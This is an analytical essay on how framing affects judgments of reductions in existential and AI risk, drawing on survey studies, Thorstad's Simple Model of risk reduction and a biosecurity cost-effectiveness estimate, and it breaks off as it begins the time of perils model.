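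*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes a New Zealand survey by Kemp and Willetts that shows the same confusion with money. One group rated how worthwhile it would be to raise spending on each of several government services by 5%. Another group rated the value of one extra dollar for each. The government was spending NZ$4,314 million on retirement income and NZ$8 million on the national symphony orchestra, so 5% more meant about NZ$216 million for pensioners and NZ$400,000 for the orchestra. Yet the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.99 across the services. Nobody told the participants what each service cost, but they could surely guess that pensions cost more than an orchestra.

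People seem to answer these questions by judging how important pensions or orchestras are, while ignoring how much of the thing is on offer. Baron's review compares five explanations and favours this one, which covers many results besides the New Zealand one. In one American survey, people would pay only 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. The explanation also fits the finding that Danes accepted a heart pill about equally often whether it cut their risk by 20% or by 60%. A donor who thinks preventing AI catastrophe is important might therefore give about as much to a programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9% as to one that lowers it to 9%.

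### Putting programmes side by side

People give more weight to amounts when they have something to compare them with. In an experiment by Kahneman and Knetsch, separate groups valued better disaster preparedness about as much as better rescue equipment, although the equipment was only one part of the preparedness. People who had just put a price on preparedness as a whole offered much less for the equipment. Baron and Greene likewise found that comparing two expenditures made people more sensitive to the size of each.

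Changing the question can also make people more sensitive to the number of deaths prevented. When Baron and Greene asked drivers how much they would pay for each death that a safety device prevented, drivers gave the same price per death whether the device prevented one death per million drivers or ten, so they valued preventing ten deaths ten times as much as preventing one, as they should. Offering people a fixed price to accept or refuse does not seem to help. In the wilderness survey, this method made people even less sensitive to the number of areas, and they valued one area more highly than three.

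All of these remedies target insensitivity to amounts. It is reasonable to infer that they would also weaken a preference for large shares, since a reader who sees "saves 100 of 200" next to "saves 150 of 1,000" can at least notice that 150 is more than 100. But comparison can also distort choices. When people chose between two road safety programmes, they picked the one that saved more lives, even where other people's answers implied that the extra lives were not worth the extra cost.

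Existential risks are harder to compare than road safety programmes, because humanity has to survive every one of those risks. Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked people to divide a fixed budget among several independent catastrophes. The overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances, so if humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, its overall chance is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%.

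Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In this problem, the better choice is the one that raises the chance of survival by the larger proportion. Going from 4% to 9% more than doubles the chance, so it is better than going from 40% to 80%, which exactly doubles it. People who compare the gains in percentage points, 5 against 40, choose wrongly.

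The effect nearly disappears at the levels of risk that most forecasters estimate. If the AI risk is 10% and an independent risk is 5%, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point raises the overall chance of survival by 0.95 points, and cutting the other risk by one point raises it by 0.90. Elga agrees that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. For larger risks, the researchers suggest showing decision makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of a list of projects to compare one by one.

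### How likely extinction would have to be

Members of the public think that extinction is fairly likely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) surveyed 185 people in the United States and 143 in China. The median estimate of the probability that humanity goes extinct within about a century was 5% among the Americans and 15% among the Chinese, though this difference could be due to chance. Respondents also said how high the probability would have to be for prevention to become the very highest priority of governments and society, and the median answers were 30% and 40%, respectively.

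These thresholds are very high for anyone who counts expected deaths. A 30% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, not counting future generations. The 5% chance that the median American already believed in amounts to 400 million.

People did not apply their thresholds consistently either. In the American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but 71% set a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that it should not be. Those percentages add to 134%, so at least a third of the sample must have given both answers.

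People also gave reducing extinction risk lower priority when they compared it with other issues than when they considered it alone. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants were first asked about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely this would have to be for prevention to become the top priority, then answered the same question about all of humanity. Someone who judges risks by expected deaths and sets the threshold for the city at 50% should set the threshold for a world of eight billion people 8,000 times lower, at 1 in 16,000.

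Participants moved in that direction, but not nearly as far. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% among people who had considered the city first and 20% among the rest. The two groups nevertheless reported similar priorities. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise current issues such as healthcare and education) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction risk), they averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference well within the range of chance.

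In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. This training was meant to make them take small chances of enormous losses seriously. Most got the practice questions right. The training didn't change their priorities or their thresholds, but it lowered their estimates of the risk. The median estimate was 5% with the training and 12% without it.

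One possible explanation is that people's priorities are fairly fixed and have little to do with the probabilities they state. If so, a campaigner who replaces "a tenth lower" with "from 10% to 9%" may improve what the public understands without much changing what it supports. But the participants' thresholds concerned the level of the risk, whereas a funder needs to know how far money can lower it. A cheap programme that removes a 1% risk is a far better use of money than spending on a 30% risk that nobody can change. Although 92% of the American sample believed that humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, the researchers did not ask by how much. Some people may rank extinction below healthcare because they doubt that money spent on preventing it would achieve anything.

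### Losing most people and losing everyone

The value of a one-point reduction also depends on how bad people think the outcome is. Many specialists consider extinction far worse than a disaster that kills most people, because it also prevents all later generations from existing. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether the public agrees. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Choosing the latter means judging extinction to be uniquely bad.

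The researchers ran the experiment with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and gave different groups different versions. The table shows the share who judged extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
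| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and utopian future | 77% | 67% |

Most people seem to think first of the victims. That would explain why their answers change when the catastrophe affects zebras or leaves people sterile, although the sterility result among Americans fell just short of statistical significance. A brief reminder that survivors could rebuild roughly doubled the share who judged extinction uniquely bad. Of 28 people whose main cause was existential risk, 24 judged it uniquely bad without any reminder.

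Schubert and colleagues suspect that the basic version does not capture people's considered views, because many participants had apparently not thought about the long term. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The utopian version stipulates that the future will be wonderful, although nobody knows whether it will be.

The result still matters for how to describe a programme that lowers the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9%. A reader who counts only immediate deaths will value it 1.25 times as highly as an equal reduction in the risk of a disaster that kills 80% of people, while a specialist may value it thousands of times as highly. They would disagree about the programme even if they agreed on both percentages and fully understood them.

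Public support for preventing extinction over other public spending also depends on the question asked. Before running the Parfit experiment, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans to compare funding for extinction prevention with funding for areas such as education and health care. The average answer was 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important and 7 meant preventing extinction was much more important. Coleman and colleagues later obtained nearly the opposite ranking.

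### Asking for "1 in X" instead of a percentage

A change in question format had a far larger effect in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 912 American college graduates alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters debated and estimated risks to humanity. The graduates answered in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' medians (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%).

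The Institute then went back to people from the same sample and showed them ten events with known odds, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people had to complete the phrase "1 in X". In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, gave the new medians as 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

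The table applies both sets of answers to a programme that removes a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, in a world of eight billion people.

| | Percentages | "1 in X" with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction by 2100, from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |
| AI estimate divided by total | two fifths | one half |
| Absolute reduction from the programme | 1 in 500 | 1 in 300 million |
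| Expected lives saved | 16 million | about 27 |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, and so did the number of lives the programme was expected to save. The ratio of the AI estimate to the total hardly changed. People apparently have a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little sense of how probable the dangers are as a group.

British polling also suggests that comparisons between risks are more robust than absolute levels. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. Only 9% named AI, far behind climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). An earlier poll that used a different method found a similar order.

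Neither set of answers in the Institute's survey is very reliable. People rarely deal with chances below 1% in daily life, so they may write "2%" when they just mean "unlikely". Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. But an answer of 1 in 30 million implies that extinction from AI is a hundred times less likely than a person dying from lightning, which is a very confident claim about a new technology. The examples may have led people to give tiny numbers.

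The Institute checked this in a follow-up that left out the rarest examples. Several people then chose the lowest probability left on the list. Rodriguez and Harris report that Karger was unsure whether these people were badly miscalibrated or just expressing that the risk is very low. If they would choose the lowest option on any list, their answers are not really numerical estimates.

Examples can also improve a guess, though the evidence here is a single guess. During the interview, Rodriguez first put the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of about 1 in 50,000.

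The original comparison changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples, so it cannot separate their effects. An experiment with four groups could: percentages with and without examples, and "1 in X" with and without them. As of September 2024 the Institute had not tried the new format on experts or superforecasters, who may be less suggestible because they work with probabilities or have thought about the question before. But even a hundredfold drop, far smaller than the public's, would matter, because it would lower the experts' 3% to 0.03%.

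Later publications from the tournament do not settle which format is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) graded forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. This is mildly reassuring about both groups, but it provides little evidence about whether either can distinguish a probability of 3% from one of 0.03%.

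Relative and absolute measures can lead to different conclusions about whether people have changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts in the tournament. In the interview, Karger describes one question on which the gap between the groups fell from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.5, while one group's estimate remained about ten times the other's. The groups therefore converged in absolute but not relative terms, as they would if, for example, estimates of 6.1% and 0.6% fell to 2.8% and 0.3%.

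### An experiment on AI risk itself

None of these studies presented the same reduction in AI risk to one group as a proportion and to another as a difference. Unless someone has run that experiment elsewhere, the claim that relative figures make AI safety work more attractive is based on an analogy with the clinical experiments. Baron's windfall experiment, which concerned public spending, found no such effect.

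The experiment would be easy to run. Each participant would read about one AI safety programme and divide a real $10 between it and a charity with well-documented results, such as one that distributes malaria nets. Three programmes and three wordings would do:

| Effect on AI risk this century | Relative wording | Absolute wording | Full wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 9% | "by a tenth" | "by 1 percentage point" | "from 10% to 9%" |
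| 2% to 1% | "by half" | "by 1 percentage point" | "from 2% to 1%" |
| 2% to 1.8% | "by a tenth" | "by 0.2 percentage points" | "from 2% to 1.8%" |

Comparing donations along a row shows the effect of the wording. The last column shows what people value when they have all the figures. Donors who care about the absolute reduction should give equally to the first two programmes and less to the third, while donors who care about the relative reduction should give most to the second and equally to the other two. Two of the relative wordings are identical, as are two of the absolute ones, so the design needs only seven groups. With 400 people in each group, or 2,800 in total, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups, which is less than a third of the average effect in the Cochrane review.

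Before reading anything, participants should state their own estimate of the risk. Given the Institute's results, a random half should answer with a percentage and the other half with "1 in X". If people who read "by a tenth" do not give more when their own estimate is higher, they are responding to the phrase and ignoring their own estimates.

To test whether the wording misled donors or only persuaded them, the researchers could then show half of each group the full figures and let everyone revise their donations. The other half would show how much donors change their donations without new information, a comparison that the Danish study in Odense lacked. If, among people who had read "by a tenth", those shown "from 10% to 9%" took back far more money than those shown nothing new, the relative wording had misled them.

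The participants should include people who award grants or work on AI, since online volunteers do not decide most of this funding. Random assignment is practical with specialists too. According to the *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to give either probabilities for fixed years or years for fixed probabilities. A similar survey could randomise the wording of a risk reduction at almost no extra cost.

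## How the starting level of risk changes the value of lowering it

Donors who pay for absolute reductions in risk will often choose different programmes from donors who pay for relative ones. Which donors do more good depends on how much humanity gains by surviving this century. If that gain were fixed, the absolute reduction would be the right guide, since cutting the risk by one percentage point would always be worth a hundredth of the gain. But humanity would still have to survive later centuries, so the gain depends on how dangerous those are.

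Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) presents a simple model in which the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) extends this model, which it calls the Simple Model and credits to both Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

### The Simple Model

The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

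The chance of surviving N centuries in a row is (1 − r)^N, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that humanity is certain to survive this century but faces the usual risk afterwards. It gets v for this century, v(1 − r) in expectation for the next, v(1 − r)² for the one after that, and so on, which adds up to v/r. This is what surviving the century is worth. A programme that lowers this century's risk by d secures it with an extra probability of d, so

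- an absolute reduction of d is worth d × v/r
- a relative reduction of f is worth fr × v/r = fv

The r cancels out in the second line, so halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth the same as halving it from 2% to 1%.

The table applies the two formulas to a programme that removes a tenth of this century's risk and to one that removes one percentage point.

| Risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Risk cut by a tenth | Risk cut by one point |
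|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 0.1v | 0.05v |
| 10% | 10v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 50v | 0.1v | 0.5v |
| 1% | 100v | 0.1v | 1v |

If AI were the only existential risk, the programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% would be in the second row and would raise the value of the future from 9v to 9.1v.

Nobody can remove more than 100% of a risk, so on this model no action that affects only this century's risk can be worth more than v. Thorstad finds this as surprising as the fact that r cancels out. Making this century perfectly safe adds only one century to the future in expectation, even though the future may be enormously valuable. If the risk is high, people who survive this century probably won't last long after it, and if the risk is low, they would probably have survived this century anyway. Thorstad's example is an action that removes a trillionth of the risk. A century with ten billion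 people alive contains a trillion life-years, so this action is worth one year of one person's life, and a donor could easily do more good by lifting a few people out of poverty.

### Why higher risk can make prevention less valuable

When a programme removes a fixed share of existential risk, a higher starting risk raises the chance that the programme makes the difference between extinction and survival. But if the same risk returns every century, a higher risk also shortens the future that the programme saves. Doubling the risk then doubles that chance but halves the length of the future saved, so the two effects cancel and the programme is no more valuable than before. Most people would expect prevention to matter more when the danger is greater, and campaigners often quote high estimates of existential risk to show that work on it deserves money, but that reasoning counts only the first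 effect.

For an absolute reduction, only the second factor depends on the starting risk, because the chance of making the difference is fixed by definition. A one-point cut saves humanity in one case out of a hundred whether the risk was 20% or 2% per century, but the civilisation it saves has a life expectancy of five centuries at 20% and fifty centuries at 2%.

Thorstad calls the result a "dialectical flip" because people who stress how high existential risk is may be weakening the case for preventing it, while sceptics who argue that it is low may be strengthening that case.

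### If later centuries are worth more, or less

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people could be alive and their lives could be better. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper on the model, models several rates of growth in this value. With linear growth, the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v, and so on. Surviving this century is then worth v/r², so a relative reduction of f is worth fv/r. The same reduction is worth fv(2 − r)/r² with quadratic growth (v, 4v, 9v and so on) and fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ with cubic growth.

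The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk. Most of the figures are Thorstad's, and those in the first row and the 10% column were calculated with the same formulas.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 10% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 1v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 19v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
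| Cubic | 60.5v | 541v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth increases every figure, but it increases those on the right, where the risk is lower, far more. With no growth, a relative reduction is worth the same whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. With linear growth, it is worth a hundred times less at 20% than at 0.2%, and with quadratic growth about 11,000 times less. The faster someone expects value to grow, the more the value of a relative reduction depends on the starting risk.

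Thorstad doubts that value will grow this fast for long. Cubic growth, for example, would require people to begin settling the stars soon, in every direction and at a steady speed. Under exponential growth, where each century is worth g times the one before, the total is infinite whenever g is at least 1/(1 − r). If the risk is 20% per century, that takes growth of only 25% per century, or about 0.2% a year. Thorstad rejects endless exponential growth as implausible, and points out that growth of 2.1% a year would take income per person past 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. That seems right, but the model can't give precise estimates if an extra 0.2% of growth a year changes its answer from four centuries' worth of value to infinity.

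The value of each century could also shrink. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle at the low levels they expect. Suppose, then, that each century is worth half as much as the one before. Surviving this century is worth 1.67v if the risk is 20% and 1.96v if it is 2%, so a one-point cut is worth about the same at either level (0.017v and 0.020v). Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.033v at 20% but only 0.004v at 2%, so the programme is worth more than eight times as much at the higher risk, as most people would expect.

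The flip happens only if there is a long future worth about as much as the present. Anyone who counts only people alive today can ignore it. This also means that Thorstad's two arguments for lowering the value of preventing extinction overlap. A shrinking population and high continuing risk each remove most of the value of the distant future, so adding the second to the first makes little further difference. In the halving example, a continuing risk of 20% lowers the value of survival by only a sixth, from 2v to 1.67v.

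### Adding the risks that a programme leaves alone

So far r has stood for all existential risk, but a programme on AI safety lowers only part of it. Split r into the risk from AI, a, and the background risk, n, so that r = a + n, again assuming that the two never strike in the same century. A relative reduction of f in the AI risk lowers the total by fa, and each point of the total is worth v/r, so the gain is

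fav/r = fav/(a + n).

Here fa/r is the relative reduction in total risk. If AI poses a 10% risk and everything else adds another 10%, the programme lowers the total from 20% to 19%, a reduction of one twentieth, so the gain is 0.05v. With a background risk of 2%, the total falls from 12% to 11% and the gain is 0.083v. With no background risk, the gain is 0.1v.

The formula also limits the flip. Hold the background risk at 10% and vary the AI risk. Removing a tenth of the AI risk is worth 0.009v if that risk is 1%, 0.05v if it is 10%, and 0.075v if it is 30%. So people who become more pessimistic about AI in particular should put a higher value on a programme that removes a tenth of the AI risk. It is pessimism about everything else that should put them off. (For a programme that removes a fixed number of points, pessimism about either lowers the value.)

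The assumption that two catastrophes never strike in the same century makes little difference. If the two risks are independent and each is 10%, the total risk is 19%. The programme then raises the chance of surviving the century by 0.9 points instead of 1, because some of the people it saves from AI die in another catastrophe, and the gain is 0.047v instead of 0.05v. Nearly all of the harm from background risk in this model occurs in later centuries.

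### A biosecurity estimate, with and without background risk

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of human extinction from biological weapons. Its method shows how much a cost-effectiveness figure can depend on background risk.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a century of better health systems worldwide would cost $250 billion. The World Bank had estimated that bringing those systems up to minimum standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed a relative reduction of only 1% in the risk of extinction, because an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would probably design a disease to defeat medical treatment. They counted extinction as a loss of 10¹⁶ life-years, equivalent to a population of ten billion living for a million years.

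That left the probability of extinction, for which they used three methods:

- Model 1 uses a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on catastrophic risk, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one.
- Model 2 starts from the chance that research on dangerous viruses leads to a pandemic, by accident or misuse, and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe.
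- Model 3 extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks, which follow a regular pattern in which larger events are rarer.

The cost per expected life-year saved ranges from 12.5 cents to $1,600. With Model 1's higher probability, for instance, the spending removes 1% of a 2% risk, or 0.02 percentage points. This saves an expected 2 trillion life-years at 12.5 cents each.

The figure of 10¹⁶ life-years is based on the assumption that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad instead assumed a constant total risk of 20% per century. A century with ten billion people alive contains 10¹² life-years, so surviving this century is worth 10¹² / 0.2, or 5 × 10¹² life-years. This is 2,000 times smaller than the original figure, so every cost per life-year is 2,000 times higher. Thorstad also calculated a more generous version, in which the same $250 billion lowers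 the biological risk by 1% in every century from now on.

| | Risk of extinction per century | Original cost per life-year | Total risk 20%, biological risk falls in every century | Total risk 20%, biological risk falls in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125–5 | $50–2,000 | $250–10,000 |
| Model 2 | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
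| Model 3 | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

Two entries for Model 1 differ from those in Thorstad's 2023 working paper, which are $50–200 and $250–1,000. The working paper lists Model 1's lower probability as 0.005, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie give 0.0005, and their $5 figure follows only from the smaller number. Correcting this error makes the upper ends of both ranges ten times higher, which helps Thorstad's argument.

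The last column is the fairer comparison because Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced "1 century's worth of global protection" and counted the threats expected in one century. Thorstad reads their estimate as a claim about lowering the risk in all centuries, but the same spending should not be expected to lower the risk permanently.

Whether $250 to $10,000 per life-year is good value depends on the alternative. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year, and every estimate in the last column is higher. But rich countries typically consider anything under $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. Model 1 is well below that threshold, Model 3 is just below it, and most of Model 2's range is above it.

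Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already recalculated their results with a discount rate of 1% a year, which has much the same effect as a constant risk because both make each future year count for slightly less than the one before. A constant risk of 20% per century works like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year, so their rate was harsher. It gave $770 to $30,000 for Model 1. They presented this as the view of a policymaker who cares mostly about the near term. Thorstad shows that people who care equally about every generation should also discount the future heavily if they think it will probably never arrive.

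Large reductions in risk can still be a good buy. The AI programme in the running example lowers risk by one percentage point, 50 to 2,000 times the reduction from the $250 billion in Model 1. With a background risk of 10%, this reduction is worth 0.05v, or 50 billion life-years. At $100 per life-year, a donor would have to give the best health charities $5 trillion to do as much good, assuming the charities could use it. The Simple Model casts much more doubt on claims that a tiny, expensive reduction in risk does more good than anything else a donor could do.

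### What people should pay to lower their own risk

Economists have similarly studied how much individuals should pay to lower their own risk of dying, and whether that amount depends on how high the risk already is.

In a standard puzzle, someone forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver can pay to have one bullet removed. People tend to value going from one bullet to none more than going from four to three. Both changes lower the risk of death by the same absolute amount, one sixth, but the first eliminates the risk while the second leaves three quarters of it. People showed a similar preference in Baron's insurance experiment, offering less when a disease had more incurable patients.

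Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, argue that a rational person should do the opposite and pay more when there are four bullets. Even after removing one of the four, the player has an even chance of dying, and most people have less use for money when they are dead. They call this the "dead-anyway" effect. For a very small reduction in risk, the most a person should pay per unit of risk is

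(utility of being alive − utility of being dead) / (expected value of one more dollar).

A higher risk of death shrinks the denominator of this fraction without changing the numerator, so the payment rises. Pratt and Zeckhauser illustrate their theory with a person who has wealth of 50 and values an extra dollar five times as much alive as dead. Under the same assumptions, if that person were playing Russian roulette, they would pay about 29 to remove the only bullet and about 38 to remove one of four.

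Large payments have an opposite effect, because people who have given up much of their wealth need the rest more urgently. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, but one person facing that whole 10% risk would be unlikely to pay that much. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's example, this effect is larger than the dead-anyway effect when people can remove a quarter of the risk, but smaller when they can remove only a tenth.

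The dead-anyway effect also depends on whether people can buy annuities and life insurance, which let them move money between the outcomes in which they live and those in which they die. Breyer and Felder point out in *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes there are no markets for either.

Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that governments should not copy the dead-anyway effect. Money is nearly worthless to a dying patient, but a health service spends the money of people who will mostly live. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before they knew who would be at high risk. If everyone were equally wealthy and had an equally good life to lose, people would choose to buy as much risk reduction as possible with each dollar, whoever received it. For public spending on ordinary deaths, then, the absolute reduction is the right measure,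 and the starting level of risk doesn't matter.

The risk of dying from something else has a different effect from a high level of the risk that a person is paying to reduce. *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) found that, under reasonable assumptions, this background risk lowers the amount the person should pay. The effect can be substantial when the background risk is large, but it is negligible when the background risk is small, as it is for most people in most years.

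The same imaginary person, with a wealth of 50, shows why the two effects differ. Suppose a disease gives them a 10% chance of dying and they face no other risk. They should pay about 2.8 per percentage point for very small reductions in that risk. If the disease instead has a 50% chance of killing them, money is worth less to them and the rate rises to about 4.3. If the disease has a 10% chance of killing them but an unrelated illness has a 50% chance, the rate falls to about 2.3. Money is again worth less to them, but half of the benefit of treatment is lost because the other illness would kill half of the people saved from the disease. If money had no value after death, the lower value of money and the lost benefit would cancel out. People care somewhat about what they leave behind, so the lost benefit has the larger effect.

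The dead-anyway effect also applies, weakly, to humanity as a whole. Money saved for the next century is useless if nobody survives to spend it, so the higher the risk, the less humanity gives up by spending the money on safety now. But this effect can raise the right amount to spend by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r), which is 1.25 at a risk of 20%. By comparison, raising the risk from 2% to 20% in the Simple Model cuts the value of survival by a factor of 10, from 50v to 5v.

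The main difference between the two theories is that a roulette player who survives goes home and lives an ordinary life, while humanity in the Simple Model faces the same risk again every century.

### Constant risk for ever

The flip depends mostly on that assumption. The model uses one symbol, r, for both this century's risk and the risk in every later century, and separating them shows which one causes the flip. If this century's risk is r and the risk in each later century is s, surviving this century is worth v/s, and a relative reduction of f is worth frv/s. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk.

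| | Later risk 2% per century | Later risk 20% per century |
|---|---|---|
| This century's risk 2% | 0.1v | 0.01v |
| This century's risk 20% | 1v | 0.1v |

The programme is worth ten times as much when the risk this century is higher (down either column) and a tenth as much when the risk in later centuries is higher (across either row). The Simple Model allows only the two cases in which both risks are equal, and the effects cancel between them. An absolute reduction of one point is worth 0.5v in the left column and 0.05v in the right, whatever the risk this century.

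The common belief that higher risk makes prevention more valuable is correct for relative reductions if the higher risk applies only to this century. Someone who raises their estimate of AI risk from 2% to 20% has to decide whether the new evidence also bears on risk in the year 2500. It might if AI is one of many dangerous technologies still to come, but it might not if the danger lies mostly in building the first very capable systems and passes once people have done so safely.

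Uncertainty about the constant risk also matters. Suppose a programme removes a tenth of a percentage point of risk, and a donor thinks the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%. The reduction is worth 0.005v in the first case and 0.5v in the second, which averages to about 0.25v. Putting the average risk of 10.1% into the formula instead gives 0.01v, about 25 times too low. Almost all the value comes from the 0.2% case, even though the programme would then be halving a small risk rather than slightly reducing a large one. Donors who are unsure about the risk should therefore average the values rather than the risks.

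The assumption that every existential catastrophe is an extinction matters less. If people survived such a catastrophe in a permanently worse state, with each later century worth a tenth of v and carrying the same risk of extinction as before, preventing it would save nine tenths as much value as preventing an extinction. The starting level of risk would affect the value of lowering that risk in the same way.

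### Does equal effort buy equal points or equal shares?

The formulas give the value of a reduction in risk, but donors pay for research, staff and computing time that they hope will produce one. Thorstad acknowledges that going from 20% to 10% may well be harder than going from 2% to 1%. If a million dollars lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points at any starting level, it does less good when the risk is high. If it lowers the risk by the same proportion, it does the same amount of good at any starting level.

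These are two cases of a more general rule, in which the number of points that a given effort removes is proportional to r^k. When k is 0, the effort removes a fixed number of points, and when k is 1, it removes a fixed share of the risk. In the Simple Model, the value of the effort is proportional to r^(k − 1), so higher risk makes the work more valuable only if k is greater than 1, meaning that doubling the risk more than doubles the number of points the same effort removes.

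The condition for a higher AI risk to make the effort more valuable is easier to meet when there is also a separate background risk. If the effort removes percentage points of AI risk in proportion to a^k, where a is the AI risk, the condition is that k is greater than AI's share of the total risk. For someone who puts AI risk and background risk at 10% each, k only has to be above one half.

Some kinds of work probably reduce risk by a fixed proportion. A monitoring system that catches one dangerous action in five would remove about a fifth of the risk from such actions, however common they are, much as statins remove about a fifth of the risk of a first heart attack. Other work comes closer to reducing risk by a fixed number of percentage points. If the theft of a powerful model by terrorists contributes one percentage point to the total risk of catastrophe, for example, preventing it removes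 that point whether the other routes to catastrophe add up to 1% or 15%.

High risk may mean that effort will achieve more, because people have neglected the problem and easy precautions are still available. It may also mean that effort will achieve less, because the problem is hard or there are many separate ways to fail. For example, if there are two independent routes to catastrophe, one with a 50% chance and the other with 10%, the total risk is 55%, and closing the first route lowers it by 45 points. If both have a 50% chance, the total is 75%, and closing the first lowers it by only 25 points.

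Nobody has measured k for AI safety work. Even the 1% in the biosecurity estimate was a cautious guess based on a figure for ordinary pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied it unchanged to extinction probabilities ranging from 2% to less than one in 600,000.

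## How later risk changes the value of lowering risk now

Many people who think AI is very dangerous also think the danger will pass. Humanity has only recently gained technologies that could destroy it, and the risk may fall and stay low once people learn to control them. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that some civilisations survive and others do not. Philosophers now use his phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk is high today but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the present period. If the hypothesis is true, surviving this century could be hundreds of times more valuable than in the Simple Model, where the risk never falls.

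### The time of perils model

*High risk, low reward* adds two quantities to the Simple Model. N is the number of dangerous centuries, counting this one, and each has the same risk r. If humanity survives all of them, the risk per century falls to the post-peril risk, s, and stays there for ever. Each century is still worth v, so the future that begins when the danger ends is worth

V_SAFE = v(1 − s)/s.
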